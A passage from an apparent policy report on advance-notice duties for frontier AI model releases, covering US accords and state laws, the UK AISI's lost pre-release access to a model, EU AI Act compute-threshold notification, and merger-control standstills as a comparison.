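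The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, did not add a waiting period. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the White House as apparently moving in the opposite direction from its June order. On 4 October Trump announced a new interagency Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

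### What reaches an authority under state law

State legislatures have placed more binding requirements on developers than Washington has, but these mainly cover publication and incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. If a developer publishes on launch day, the state sees the report at the same time as the public.

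Developers must report to the state itself, through California's Office of Emergency Services, mostly after something has gone wrong. They have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries could alert the state earlier if they mention an unreleased model, but the schedule is not tied to release dates. A developer could file a summary in January, finish a model in February and release it in March without warning the state.

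After amendments in 2026, New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. Developers again publish at or before deployment, but they have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The register will show which companies build frontier models, which would help an authority work out whom to ask, but it won't show which models are about to be released.

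Neither law gives an authority a fixed number of days before a release, or access to the model during that time. Illinois's SB 315 may set different timing rules from California's, so a UK drafter should check its text.

### September and October 2026

Before September, AISI had been among the first to get access to Anthropic's strongest models. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that few other bodies had been able to use Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief. AISI was still testing Mythos 5 in late July, after the export ban had ended.

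On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations. AISI had not tested it, although similar bodies in the US had received access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* on the Greek news site Enikos. British officials told the Financial Times they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

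The restriction to American customers does not fully explain why AISI was excluded. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected US organisations after a government review, yet AISI could still test it. Between the two models, either Anthropic's policy changed or the US government wanted something different.

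OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week, and AISI had tested it beforehand, so AISI had not lost all access at the start of September.

On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the committee had asked in July for a meeting, heard nothing definite for almost two months, and then received a date in the conference recess, when MPs would be away. He asked for a reply by 15 September. His letter doesn't mention Mythos 5.1 or access to models.

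In a letter to Byrne later that month, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had said nobody outside the US could use Mythos 5.1 when it released the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also confirmed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and described long-standing arrangements with the major developers. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that he claimed continuing pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models. This was a narrower claim than the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had made in May.

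The letter is the firmest evidence about the episode, because a named official signed it and had to answer to Parliament for it. It shows that AISI missed one model. The press accounts do not report de Zoete giving a reason or mentioning a request from Washington.

That request became public on 24 September, two days after Anthropic unveiled Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official explained that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

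The next day a British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The request very probably happened, since three people on both sides of the Atlantic gave the same account, but no named American official had confirmed it. No one published the request's wording or date, or the length of the US review that AISI would have to wait for.

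The official's explanation fits the June order better than it fits the facts. The order lets the US government see a model first and then help choose the trusted partners who see it next. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order places it after the US government. But in August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. A policy covering every new frontier model would also have covered GPT-6 Astra, so either the US had finished reviewing Astra early enough for AISI to test it too, or officials applied the policy unevenly.

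Narayan announced in a speech at Imperial College London on Monday 12 October that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position after he lobbied it. But Narayan spoke of working with the US government to "retain" access, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss.

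This speech came six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1, but it does not show that AISI recovered everything it had missed. Gemini is Google's model, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not list all the models AISI was testing. Google had also announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to it, so AISI's tests on 12 October may have overlapped with use by early customers. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models.

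### What a UK duty to notify would have changed

A UK law requiring developers to announce releases in advance would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. According to de Zoete, AISI was talking to Anthropic every day, so it may already have known that a new model was coming, but it did not have the model itself.

Notice might still have helped ministers, who had something to negotiate over but apparently little time. Access returned 18 days after Politico's report. If Narayan's lobbying did bring about the reversal, a formal notification in early August would have let him start before Mythos 5.1 came out, perhaps in time for AISI to test it. A notification would also have left a dated record. Without one, Parliament had to work out what had happened from press reports and a director's letter.

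Even this assumes that the duty would have applied. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the US, so a duty triggered by release in the UK would not have required it to notify the UK authorities. A duty triggered by a first release anywhere in the world would have covered the model, but it would be harder to justify and to enforce against a company not yet offering the product to UK customers. A standstill would have had even less effect, because there was no UK release to delay.

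The duty would have had more force with models that developers want to sell in Britain, such as Claude Opus 5.5, but even then the American review could use up the notice period. Suppose a developer notifies Washington and London on the same day, 30 days before it gives a model to its first partners. If American reviewers take all 30 days and AISI has to wait its turn, AISI gets the model on the same day as the partners, with no time to test it first. AISI's testing time before general release would then depend on how long the developer kept the model with its partners.

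A legal power to demand access would put more pressure on the developer, but it would also expose it to conflicting demands from the UK and US governments. In September the US government seems to have relied on a request, which a company could in principle decline by citing a binding UK duty. In June it used export controls, and while they were in force Anthropic would probably have broken American law by giving Mythos 5 to AISI staff who were not US nationals, whatever a British statute required. UK legislation can't remove that risk, so AISI's access to the strongest American models would still depend partly on an understanding with Washington.

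## The EU AI Act: notice when a model crosses a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires a company that trains a large enough AI model to notify a public authority, which can fine the company if it doesn't. The United States leaves such notice up to developers. The EU duty has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers companies based outside the EU if they put the model on the EU market, so it applies to the American developers whose models AISI tests.

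A developer must give this notice if training the model uses enough computation, whether or not a release is near. The authority can therefore learn of a model months before its launch, but the developer need not include a launch date.

The authority is the European Commission, which supervises these models through its AI Office. The Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

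### Which models the duty covers

The European Commission sorts models by training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs). Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers of such models have duties on documentation and copyright. The duty to notify applies only to models the Act calls "with systemic risk", whose abilities are among the most advanced and could cause harm on a large scale.

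The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways into that group. A model belongs if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also belongs if the Commission decides, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that its abilities or impact are equivalent. Because abilities are hard to judge in a half-trained model, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless its developer can show otherwise.

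That threshold is a fixed number, but the most advanced models change every few months. The Commission must amend the threshold through secondary legislation when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. As of 27 July 2026, Article 51 still set it at 10^25.

Besides the main training run, developers must count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including samples they later throw away. They can leave out safety evaluations and failed experiments. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger "parent" model, they can also leave out the parent's training. A distilled model can therefore stay below the threshold even if it inherits much of its parent's ability.

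### What the developer sends, and what the Commission can do with it

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The two weeks are an outer limit, so a developer that knows earlier and has the figures ready shouldn't wait until the end of the period.

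The notice must contain the information necessary to show that the model meets the condition. In its guidelines, the Commission asks in particular for the developer's estimate of training compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer reached it, including any approximations. A developer could fit the whole notice on a page, for example by giving an estimate of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and a paragraph on method.

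The developer can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. It has to prove this. The European Commission expects evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture and training data. Arguing that safeguards will contain the risk is not enough, because the Commission considers that the model still poses that risk. Before the Commission rejects the arguments, the developer can see a draft decision and reply.

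Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, but this matters less because the developer must meet all its other obligations while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those obligations end on the day it informs the developer of its decision. The developer must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

The Commission can designate a model without a notice from its developer. If the model passed the threshold, the Commission can also fine the developer for not notifying. It can also designate a smaller model that it judges equivalent under the annex. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation with a formal alert. A developer whose model was designated under the annex must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

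A developer gains little by withholding notice, because the duties to assess and reduce a model's risks apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, not from the date of the notice or the designation.

### When a developer "knows" that a model will cross the line

The part of the rule about knowledge can make the notice early, because without it a developer could wait until the computation had passed 10^25 FLOP. According to *Recital 112*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, training a large model takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

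The Commission goes further in its guidelines, saying that developers should estimate the total computation before they start the main training run, since planning comes before that run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer should notify the Commission within two weeks of making it. If the estimate is below, the developer should track its actual use and notify the Commission if it later becomes clear that the model will cross the threshold.

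Developers may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission describes two methods. The first uses hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed the chips achieve on average. The other method suits many large language models and needs only the design of the model and the amount of data:

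C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (in effect, the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

Both formulas use quantities that a developer must settle before it can book the chips, so it is difficult for a developer to claim that a large run crossed the threshold by surprise. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. A developer could argue before the court that planning a run is not the same as knowing it will cross the threshold, since companies abandon or shorten runs.

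A company that has not decided whether to release a model could also claim that it has nothing to notify yet, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission's guidance for the transition in August 2025 refers to models that developers train "with a view to" placing them on the market, which leaves some room for that claim.

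### A 90-day training run

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day run that will use 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would need about 10,400 Nvidia H100 chips under the Commission's assumptions of a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation. The second formula gives the same amount of compute for a model with 400 billion parameters that processes about 17 trillion tokens.

The threshold is a quarter of the run's total computation, so if computation accumulates at a constant rate, the run crosses the threshold after a quarter of its duration. The table shows the dates, assuming the developer makes its estimate 30 days before the run begins.

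| Event | Day of the run | Days before training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer completes its estimate | −30 | 120 |
| Notice due, counting from the estimate | −16 | 106 |
| Training starts | 0 | 90 |
| Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| Notice due, if nobody foresaw the crossing | 36.5 | 53.5 |
| Training ends | 90 | 0 |

The Commission learns of the model about 53 days before training ends on the loosest reading, and more than two weeks before training begins on its own reading. The 30% margin makes little difference. If the true total were 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 90 days, the run would cross the threshold on day 32 and the latest date for notice would be day 46.

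Runs that end close to the threshold produce much shorter notice. Suppose a developer plans a 90-day run to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. On day 85 it likes the results and decides to extend the run by 20 days at the same rate. It now knows the model will cross the threshold on day 100, so notice is due by day 99, 11 days before training ends. If the developer releases the model two weeks after training ends, the Commission may have had only 25 days' notice.

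A developer could also cross the threshold without noticing. An estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30% error could mean a true total of about 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer discovers the mistake a month after launch, it can argue that its two weeks to notify start then. This is unlikely to happen with very large models, which exceed the threshold by too wide a margin.

### No release date, no standstill, no testing window

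According to Recital 112, notification helps the AI Office anticipate releases and lets developers start talking to it early. The recital adds that this is especially important for open-source models, because the authorities may find it harder to enforce the rules once a developer has published the weights. But neither Article 52 nor the Commission's list of what a notice should contain calls for a planned release date or the form of release. The notice in the worked example would tell the AI Office that a developer was training a model with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but not whether the launch was planned for the following month or the following year, or whether the weights would be public.

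The AI Office can ask, and it encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, but the answer depends on the developer's goodwill, much as it does in the UK.

Article 52 also imposes no standstill of the kind found in merger law, so a developer can notify, hear nothing and release the model. Strictly speaking, the EU rule therefore sets no notice period. The time between notice and release may be long, but it depends on how long training takes.

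The notice also does not give the AI Office access to the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had a separate power to evaluate models, and it has told developers outside the code of practice to expect more requests for access throughout a model's life. Early notice makes that power more useful because officials know whom to ask, but Article 52 does not set aside any time for testing.

The Commission's definition of a model leaves a further gap. Its guidelines start a model's life at the main training run and count all the developer's later work on it, before or after release, as part of the same model. This makes sense for continuing duties such as risk assessment, but it also lets a developer notify once and then keep improving the model without notifying again. If the Commission had already been notified of a model, a jump like the one AISI measured between two checkpoints of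 Claude Mythos Preview would not require another notice under Article 52.

The duty also depends on whether the model is placed on the EU market. A model offered only to American organisations, as Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1, is probably not covered while that restriction lasts. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Using a model to speed up the company's own research might not count.

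### What the Code of Practice adds for its signatories

The Act gives little detail on how developers of the largest models should assess risk, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills it in. Signing the code is a straightforward way to show compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must explain to the AI Office how else it complies. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets several time limits, some counted from the notification and some from the release.

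The first document a signatory must submit is its framework, which describes how it assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The signatory must give the framework final internal approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the worked example, a developer that notified on day 36.5 would have to approve its framework by day 64.5, and the AI Office would have it about a week later, well before training ended. In the extended-run example, with notice on day 99 and release on day 124, the release date sets the deadline. The framework would be due by day 110, and the AI Office might see it only a week before launch.

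The two-week limit comes closest to a notice period, but it applies to a document about the company's general procedures. A developer that already has an approved framework from an earlier model may have nothing new to send. The framework must still include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached. The company can give this estimate as a range or a set of probabilities, so the AI Office learns of a trend rather than a specific date.

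The model report covers the model itself. It contains the evaluation results, the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and a description of the access and resources its evaluators had. A signatory must give the AI Office this report by the time it places the model on the market, so it can send the report as late as launch day.

To make releases easier, the code lets a signatory delay the full report by up to 15 business days, or three weeks, if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still provide an interim report without delay, explaining why it decided to go ahead and describing any material changes to the wider risk landscape. If the developer in the worked example released its model on day 150, the AI Office might receive the full evaluation results on day 171.

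When a developer deliberately changes a model already on the market enough to undermine its earlier safety case, it must complete a new risk assessment and update its report before releasing the change. The AI Office gets the updated report within five business days of the report's approval, by which time customers may already have the new version. This partly makes up for the rule that developers notify only once, since the AI Office learns of big changes soon after they happen.

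The code gives 20 business days as an indicative minimum for evaluating most risks, but it does not tie its reporting deadlines to that period. A signatory could give its evaluators all 20 days and still send their results to the AI Office on the day of the launch.

The code gives independent evaluators a firmer role than the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul do. A signatory that doesn't involve independent evaluators before release must justify this in its report. After release, it must normally give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, to the model's visible reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The requirement to give access to the version with the fewest safeguards applies only once the public can use the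 model.

Signatories promise to release a model only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt the code. The chapter is strongest on what companies must do before a release, but it gives the AI Office few days to act on what the companies find.

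### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not punish breaches. Developers that had already trained a model above the threshold, were training one or planned to train one for later release were expected to notify within two weeks of 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

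That period ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, request measures up to and including a recall, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers file their notifications through EU SEND, a secure document service, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also use it to submit their frameworks, model reports and serious incident reports. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Article 52 does not require the list to show when each developer notified, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether notices arrive on time. A dispute over a late notice would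 become public only if the Commission or the company disclosed it.

Such a dispute would probably depend on when the developer knew that its model would cross the threshold. The Commission would be reasonably well placed to find out, because it can demand information and developers are expected to document the assumptions behind their estimates. A dated contract for 10,000 chips would be good evidence of a company's plans. If the rule instead depended on when a company realised its model was dangerous, officials would have to reconstruct the opinions of its staff.

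UK authorities get no direct benefit from this. Under Article 52, developers notify the Commission, which must keep their information confidential. The article does not provide for sharing the notices with AISI.

### Is compute the right trigger?

Critics object that training compute is too weak an indicator of what a model can do. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that thresholds based on a single number depart significantly from the Act's original approach, which did not favour any technology and considered the context in which people use a system. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

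A small amount of further training can change a model's abilities substantially. The law firm DLA Piper reports cases in which institutions quickly changed the abilities of models with public weights by fine-tuning them with little data and far less than a third of the original computation. The Commission generally treats an outside company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one only above that one-third share. In the worked example, that would take more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Abilities can also grow without further training. The code of practice lists access to additional tools and more computation while the model is running among the changes that may call for a new risk assessment, and neither adds to training compute.

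Another weakness of the threshold is that compute can be hard to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes the difficulty of estimating compute for complex model designs, calls for standard methods, and discusses the problems an authority faces in verifying a developer's figure. An error of 30% is harmless for a run four times over the threshold, but it matters for models near the threshold, where a developer could choose an estimate that falls below it.

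Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the most suitable measure currently available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, and that it correlates with abilities and risks. Recital 112 gives a stronger reason to base a notification duty on compute, which is that developers know the figure in advance. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a test on an early checkpoint may understate the finished model's abilities, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. *Recital 111*, as published on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, also acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release. A trigger based on measured abilities would therefore tend to produce late notice, leaving testers less time.

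The reply works best if compute is used only to decide which developers have to notify, not to judge how dangerous their models are. Including a harmless model then adds little burden, since the notice is just an estimate and a description of the method. The burden is greater in the EU, because the same threshold also triggers the full set of duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and security. That gives developers a reason to contest the classification or keep a training run just under the threshold.

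The early timing does not help with models that are dangerous but small. A distilled model, or one trained with much more efficient methods, may never reach 10^25 FLOP, so the Act relies on the Commission to designate it. The Commission can designate only models it knows about, and it will usually learn of these at release unless the developer volunteers the information or an outsider alerts it during training.

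## Merger control: notice with a bar on completing the deal

A developer that notifies the European Commission of a large AI model can release it without waiting for a reply, whereas companies that notify the Commission of a large merger must wait until it clears the deal. Competition authorities have run standstills of this kind for decades. Some publish how long their reviews take, so a UK legislator can compare the waits set in law with how long companies actually wait.

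### Why authorities want to know before a deal closes

A merger can harm customers by removing a competitor that kept prices down. If an authority waited for prices to rise before ordering the companies to separate, they would already have joined their computer systems, closed offices and shared commercial secrets. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns in *Mergers* (2025), its procedural guidance, that remedies are more likely to fail after a deal is completed. The business it wants sold may be hard to separate from the rest of the merged company, and the buyer has less reason to sell quickly. If the business has declined in the meantime, the CMA may make the buyer sell more than it originally bought.

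The United States learned this through slow court cases. El Paso Natural Gas bought another pipeline company in 1957, and the government's case to undo the purchase lasted until 1974. Two years later Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which took effect in 1978, according to course notes by Collins (2026), who teaches merger law at Georgetown University. Both companies in a large deal must now report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and wait before closing. The European Community adopted its own merger regulation in 1989 and replaced it in 2004 with *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004*, which still applies.

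### The American and European clocks

In the US, the first waiting period lasts 30 days, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. The companies may not close the deal until that period has passed or the government ends it early, according to the FTC's website. Before the 30 days are up, either agency can look more closely by issuing a "second request" for information and documents. The companies must then wait 30 days after substantially complying, or 10 days for a cash tender offer (a public offer to buy shares for cash) and some bankruptcy sales.

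Suppose two companies file on 1 March and receive a second request on 31 March. If they take until 30 June to gather the documents, the second wait ends on 30 July, five months after they filed. The companies control the longest part of that timetable, so they have a strong reason to answer quickly. Once the wait is over, they can close the deal unless the agency persuades a federal court to stop them.

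EU law makes notification compulsory for mergers with a "Community dimension", which depends mainly on the companies' turnover. The companies may not carry out the merger until they have notified it and it has been cleared, according to a procedural chart by the European Commission (2021). The Commission has 25 working days for its first examination. That becomes 35 working days if a member state asks to take over the case or the companies offer commitments, such as selling part of the business, according to Better Regulation's *Article 10 Time limits for initiating proceedings and for decisions*. The Commission can then open a longer second phase, during which the companies still may not carry out the merger. If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger is presumed to be cleared.

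### Voluntary notice in the UK

UK companies do not have to notify the CMA of a merger. If they choose to, the CMA has a first phase of 40 working days to decide whether there is a realistic prospect that the merger will substantially lessen competition. If there is, it opens an in-depth second phase or accepts a remedy from the companies. The companies are automatically barred from completing the merger only once the second phase starts, according to Legal 500, a guide to law firms.

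To fill that gap, the CMA can order companies to keep their businesses separate while it investigates. Law360's *BT, TalkTalk Ordered To Pause Merger Amid CMA Probe* describes an order that temporarily stopped BT from combining its operations with those of TalkTalk, a smaller broadband provider it was rescuing for £400 million. *UK merger control* (O'Carroll, 2026), a presentation by a senior CMA official, reports that in the financial year 2025/26 the CMA used this power in 12 mergers that companies had already completed.

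The CMA can also investigate a merger that nobody notified, normally for up to four months after completion, and can force the buyer to sell what it bought. In October 2022 it ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images that Meta had bought in 2020. Some companies still do not notify the CMA of their deals. Of the 40 first-phase investigations the CMA opened in 2024, 23 concerned deals it had called in on its own initiative, according to Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat*. In 2025 the figure was 9 out of 34.

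### The short wait for large technology firms

Parliament has made advance notice compulsory for a small group of very large technology firms. These are firms that the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status" in a digital market, as it did with Google and Apple in October 2025. Under section 57 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, such a firm must report a deal before it takes place if the deal gives the firm a large enough stake in a company with UK links and the firm pays at least £25 million. This duty has applied since 1 January 2025, according to the official notes to the Act's first part, *Digital Markets*.

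Section 63 of the same Act forbids the firm to go ahead until it has submitted a report and five working days have passed since the CMA accepted it. The CMA first has five working days to decide whether the report is good enough to accept, according to the law firm Ashurst. The whole wait may therefore be about two weeks, although the CMA can let the firm proceed sooner. A firm that breaks the rule without a reasonable excuse risks a penalty of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to Gowling WLG's *UK merger control key changes*.

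The CMA has ten working days to decide whether to investigate a merger, which would be far too short for the investigation itself. If it decides to investigate, it can order the companies to stay apart while it works. The compulsory wait can be short because the CMA can use this separate power to extend the delay in the few cases that need it.

| Regime | Must companies notify? | First wait or review | When it starts | Bar on completion | Source |
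|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Yes, for large deals | 30 days; after a second request, 30 days from substantial compliance | When the companies file | Yes, until the wait ends | FTC, American Action Forum |
| EU | Yes, for mergers above turnover thresholds | 25 working days, or 35 in some cases | The working day after complete notification | Yes, until clearance | European Commission, Better Regulation |
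| UK, most companies | No | 40 working days | The working day after the CMA confirms that it has enough information | Not automatic in the first phase | CMA, Legal 500 |
| UK, designated technology firms | Yes, for deals of at least £25 million | 5 working days | The working day after the CMA accepts the report | Yes, until the wait ends | *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* |

The UK government proposed further changes in January 2026, including tighter tests for which mergers the CMA may review and up to 20 working days, instead of 10, to consider remedies at the end of the first phase, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Proposals To Improve The Mergers And Markets Regimes* (2026). Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom* reports that the government confirmed the changes in May and that legislation is expected to follow. None of the changes either source describes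 would make notification compulsory or shorten the 40 days.

### What counts as a complete notice

A deadline on the authority gives companies a reason to file early and leave things out. If the clock started with any filing, a company could send an incomplete form and answer questions slowly until the time ran out. The EU rule prevents this by starting the 25 working days only after the Commission has complete information. If a company leaves out its sales figures and supplies them three weeks later, the review period starts three weeks later and the Commission still has its full 25 days.

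Companies notify the CMA of a merger on a standard form, the Merger Notice. The CMA usually confirms that a notice is complete within five working days, or ten at most, and its 40-working-day review begins on the next working day. It can also start the review without a complete form if it believes it has enough information. Companies can ask it to drop questions that aren't relevant to their case. The merger must be public before the formal review can begin.

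The CMA can still reject a notice during the 40 days if it suspects that the information is false or misleading or that the companies don't intend to complete the deal. It can also reject one if the companies leave out something the form required or, without a reasonable excuse, miss a deadline for answering a formal demand. After clearance, it can reopen the case if the companies withheld important information.

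Simple cases can take a shorter route. The EU has a short form for mergers that are unlikely to cause concern. In the UK, a company that thinks its merger is harmless can send the CMA a short briefing paper instead of a notice. The CMA received 217 of these in 2025/26, up from 39 in 2017/18, according to O'Carroll. The CMA may reply that it has no further questions, but the reply is not binding, and between 2017/18 and 2025/26 it called in seven deals after sending this reply.

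### The talks before the clock starts

The UK's 40 working days leave out much of the review. Before a company files formally, it sends a draft notice and the CMA responds with questions. The CMA may also meet the company's managers, ask the public for comments and contact customers and competitors. The table below gives O'Carroll's average lengths, in working days, for these talks and for the first phase. The last column adds the two averages, which may not cover exactly the same cases.

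| Financial year | Talks before formal notice | First phase | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| 2017/18 | 28 | 34 | 62 |
| 2020/21 | 57 | 35 | 92 |
| 2022/23 | 71 | 38 | 109 |
| 2024/25 | 71 | 36 | 107 |
| 2025/26 | 57 | 29 | 86 |

The length of the first phase hardly changed until 2025/26, because the law caps it at 40 working days. The talks have no legal limit, and they took two and a half times as long in 2022/23 as in 2017/18. Brexit probably explains part of the increase, since from 2021 the CMA had to review large international mergers that it had previously left to the European Commission. A company that relied on the statutory limit to plan a merger in 2024/25 would have badly underestimated the wait, which averaged 107 working days (about 21 weeks), plus another six months for in-depth cases.

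In 2025 the CMA set itself targets of completing the talks within 40 working days and clearing straightforward cases within 25 working days of the formal start. It restated both in its *Mergers charter one year on* (2026). It met both targets in every case where it received a draft notice on or after 20 June 2025. In these cases the talks took 39 working days on average, down from 71 the year before, and straightforward clearances took 24, down from 36. The target for the talks did not apply to three cases, two because the companies opted out and one because the CMA decided that it should not.

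These figures come from the authority that set the targets, and an average of 39 days against a limit of 40 suggests that most cases used nearly all the time allowed. *The CMA's 4Ps mergers reform*, by the American law firm Weil, also raises the concern that the 40 days start only when the CMA has a sufficiently complete draft, so the talks may simply move to an earlier stage. The CMA's guidance already tells companies to get in touch at least two weeks before sending a first draft. If a UK AI law set a fixed testing period but let the authority decide when a notice was complete, developers could face the same unofficial wait.

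### Stopping the clock and finishing early

The American second request works as a pause, because the second 30 days don't begin until the companies have answered. In the EU, the Commission can suspend its deadline when the companies are to blame for missing information. The CMA rarely suspends its first phase. O'Carroll's figures show 17 suspensions from 2015/16 to 2025/26, against 565 first-phase outcomes (about 3%), and none in the last two years. The long talks before the first phase are probably the reason, since the CMA doesn't start the clock until it has most of what it needs.

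Authorities can also finish before the time runs out. American companies can ask for "early termination" of the 30-day waiting period, and for most of a decade the agencies granted 73% to 81% of requests. They suspended the practice in February 2021. Petrizzi and Johnson, two FTC officials, attributed the suspension to the change of administration and an unprecedented volume of filings. The agencies called it temporary, but in fiscal year 2022 they granted only 5 of 1,345 requests, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank that called the suspension a needless and costly burden on harmless mergers.

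By May 2026 the agencies were again publishing lists of early terminations (Federal Register, 2026). The episode is a warning for a new UK regime, because a company can't plan around early clearance if the authority may stop granting it whenever its staff are busy. A developer with a harmless model and a fixed 30-day wait would have to plan for all 30 days.

Clearance does not last indefinitely either. In the US, companies have one year after the waiting period to complete a deal, according to the FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements*. In the UK, the CMA can re-examine a notified merger if the companies have not completed it within six months of the end of the first phase. Markets change, so a year-old finding that a merger is harmless may no longer hold.

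### What Altice paid for acting too soon

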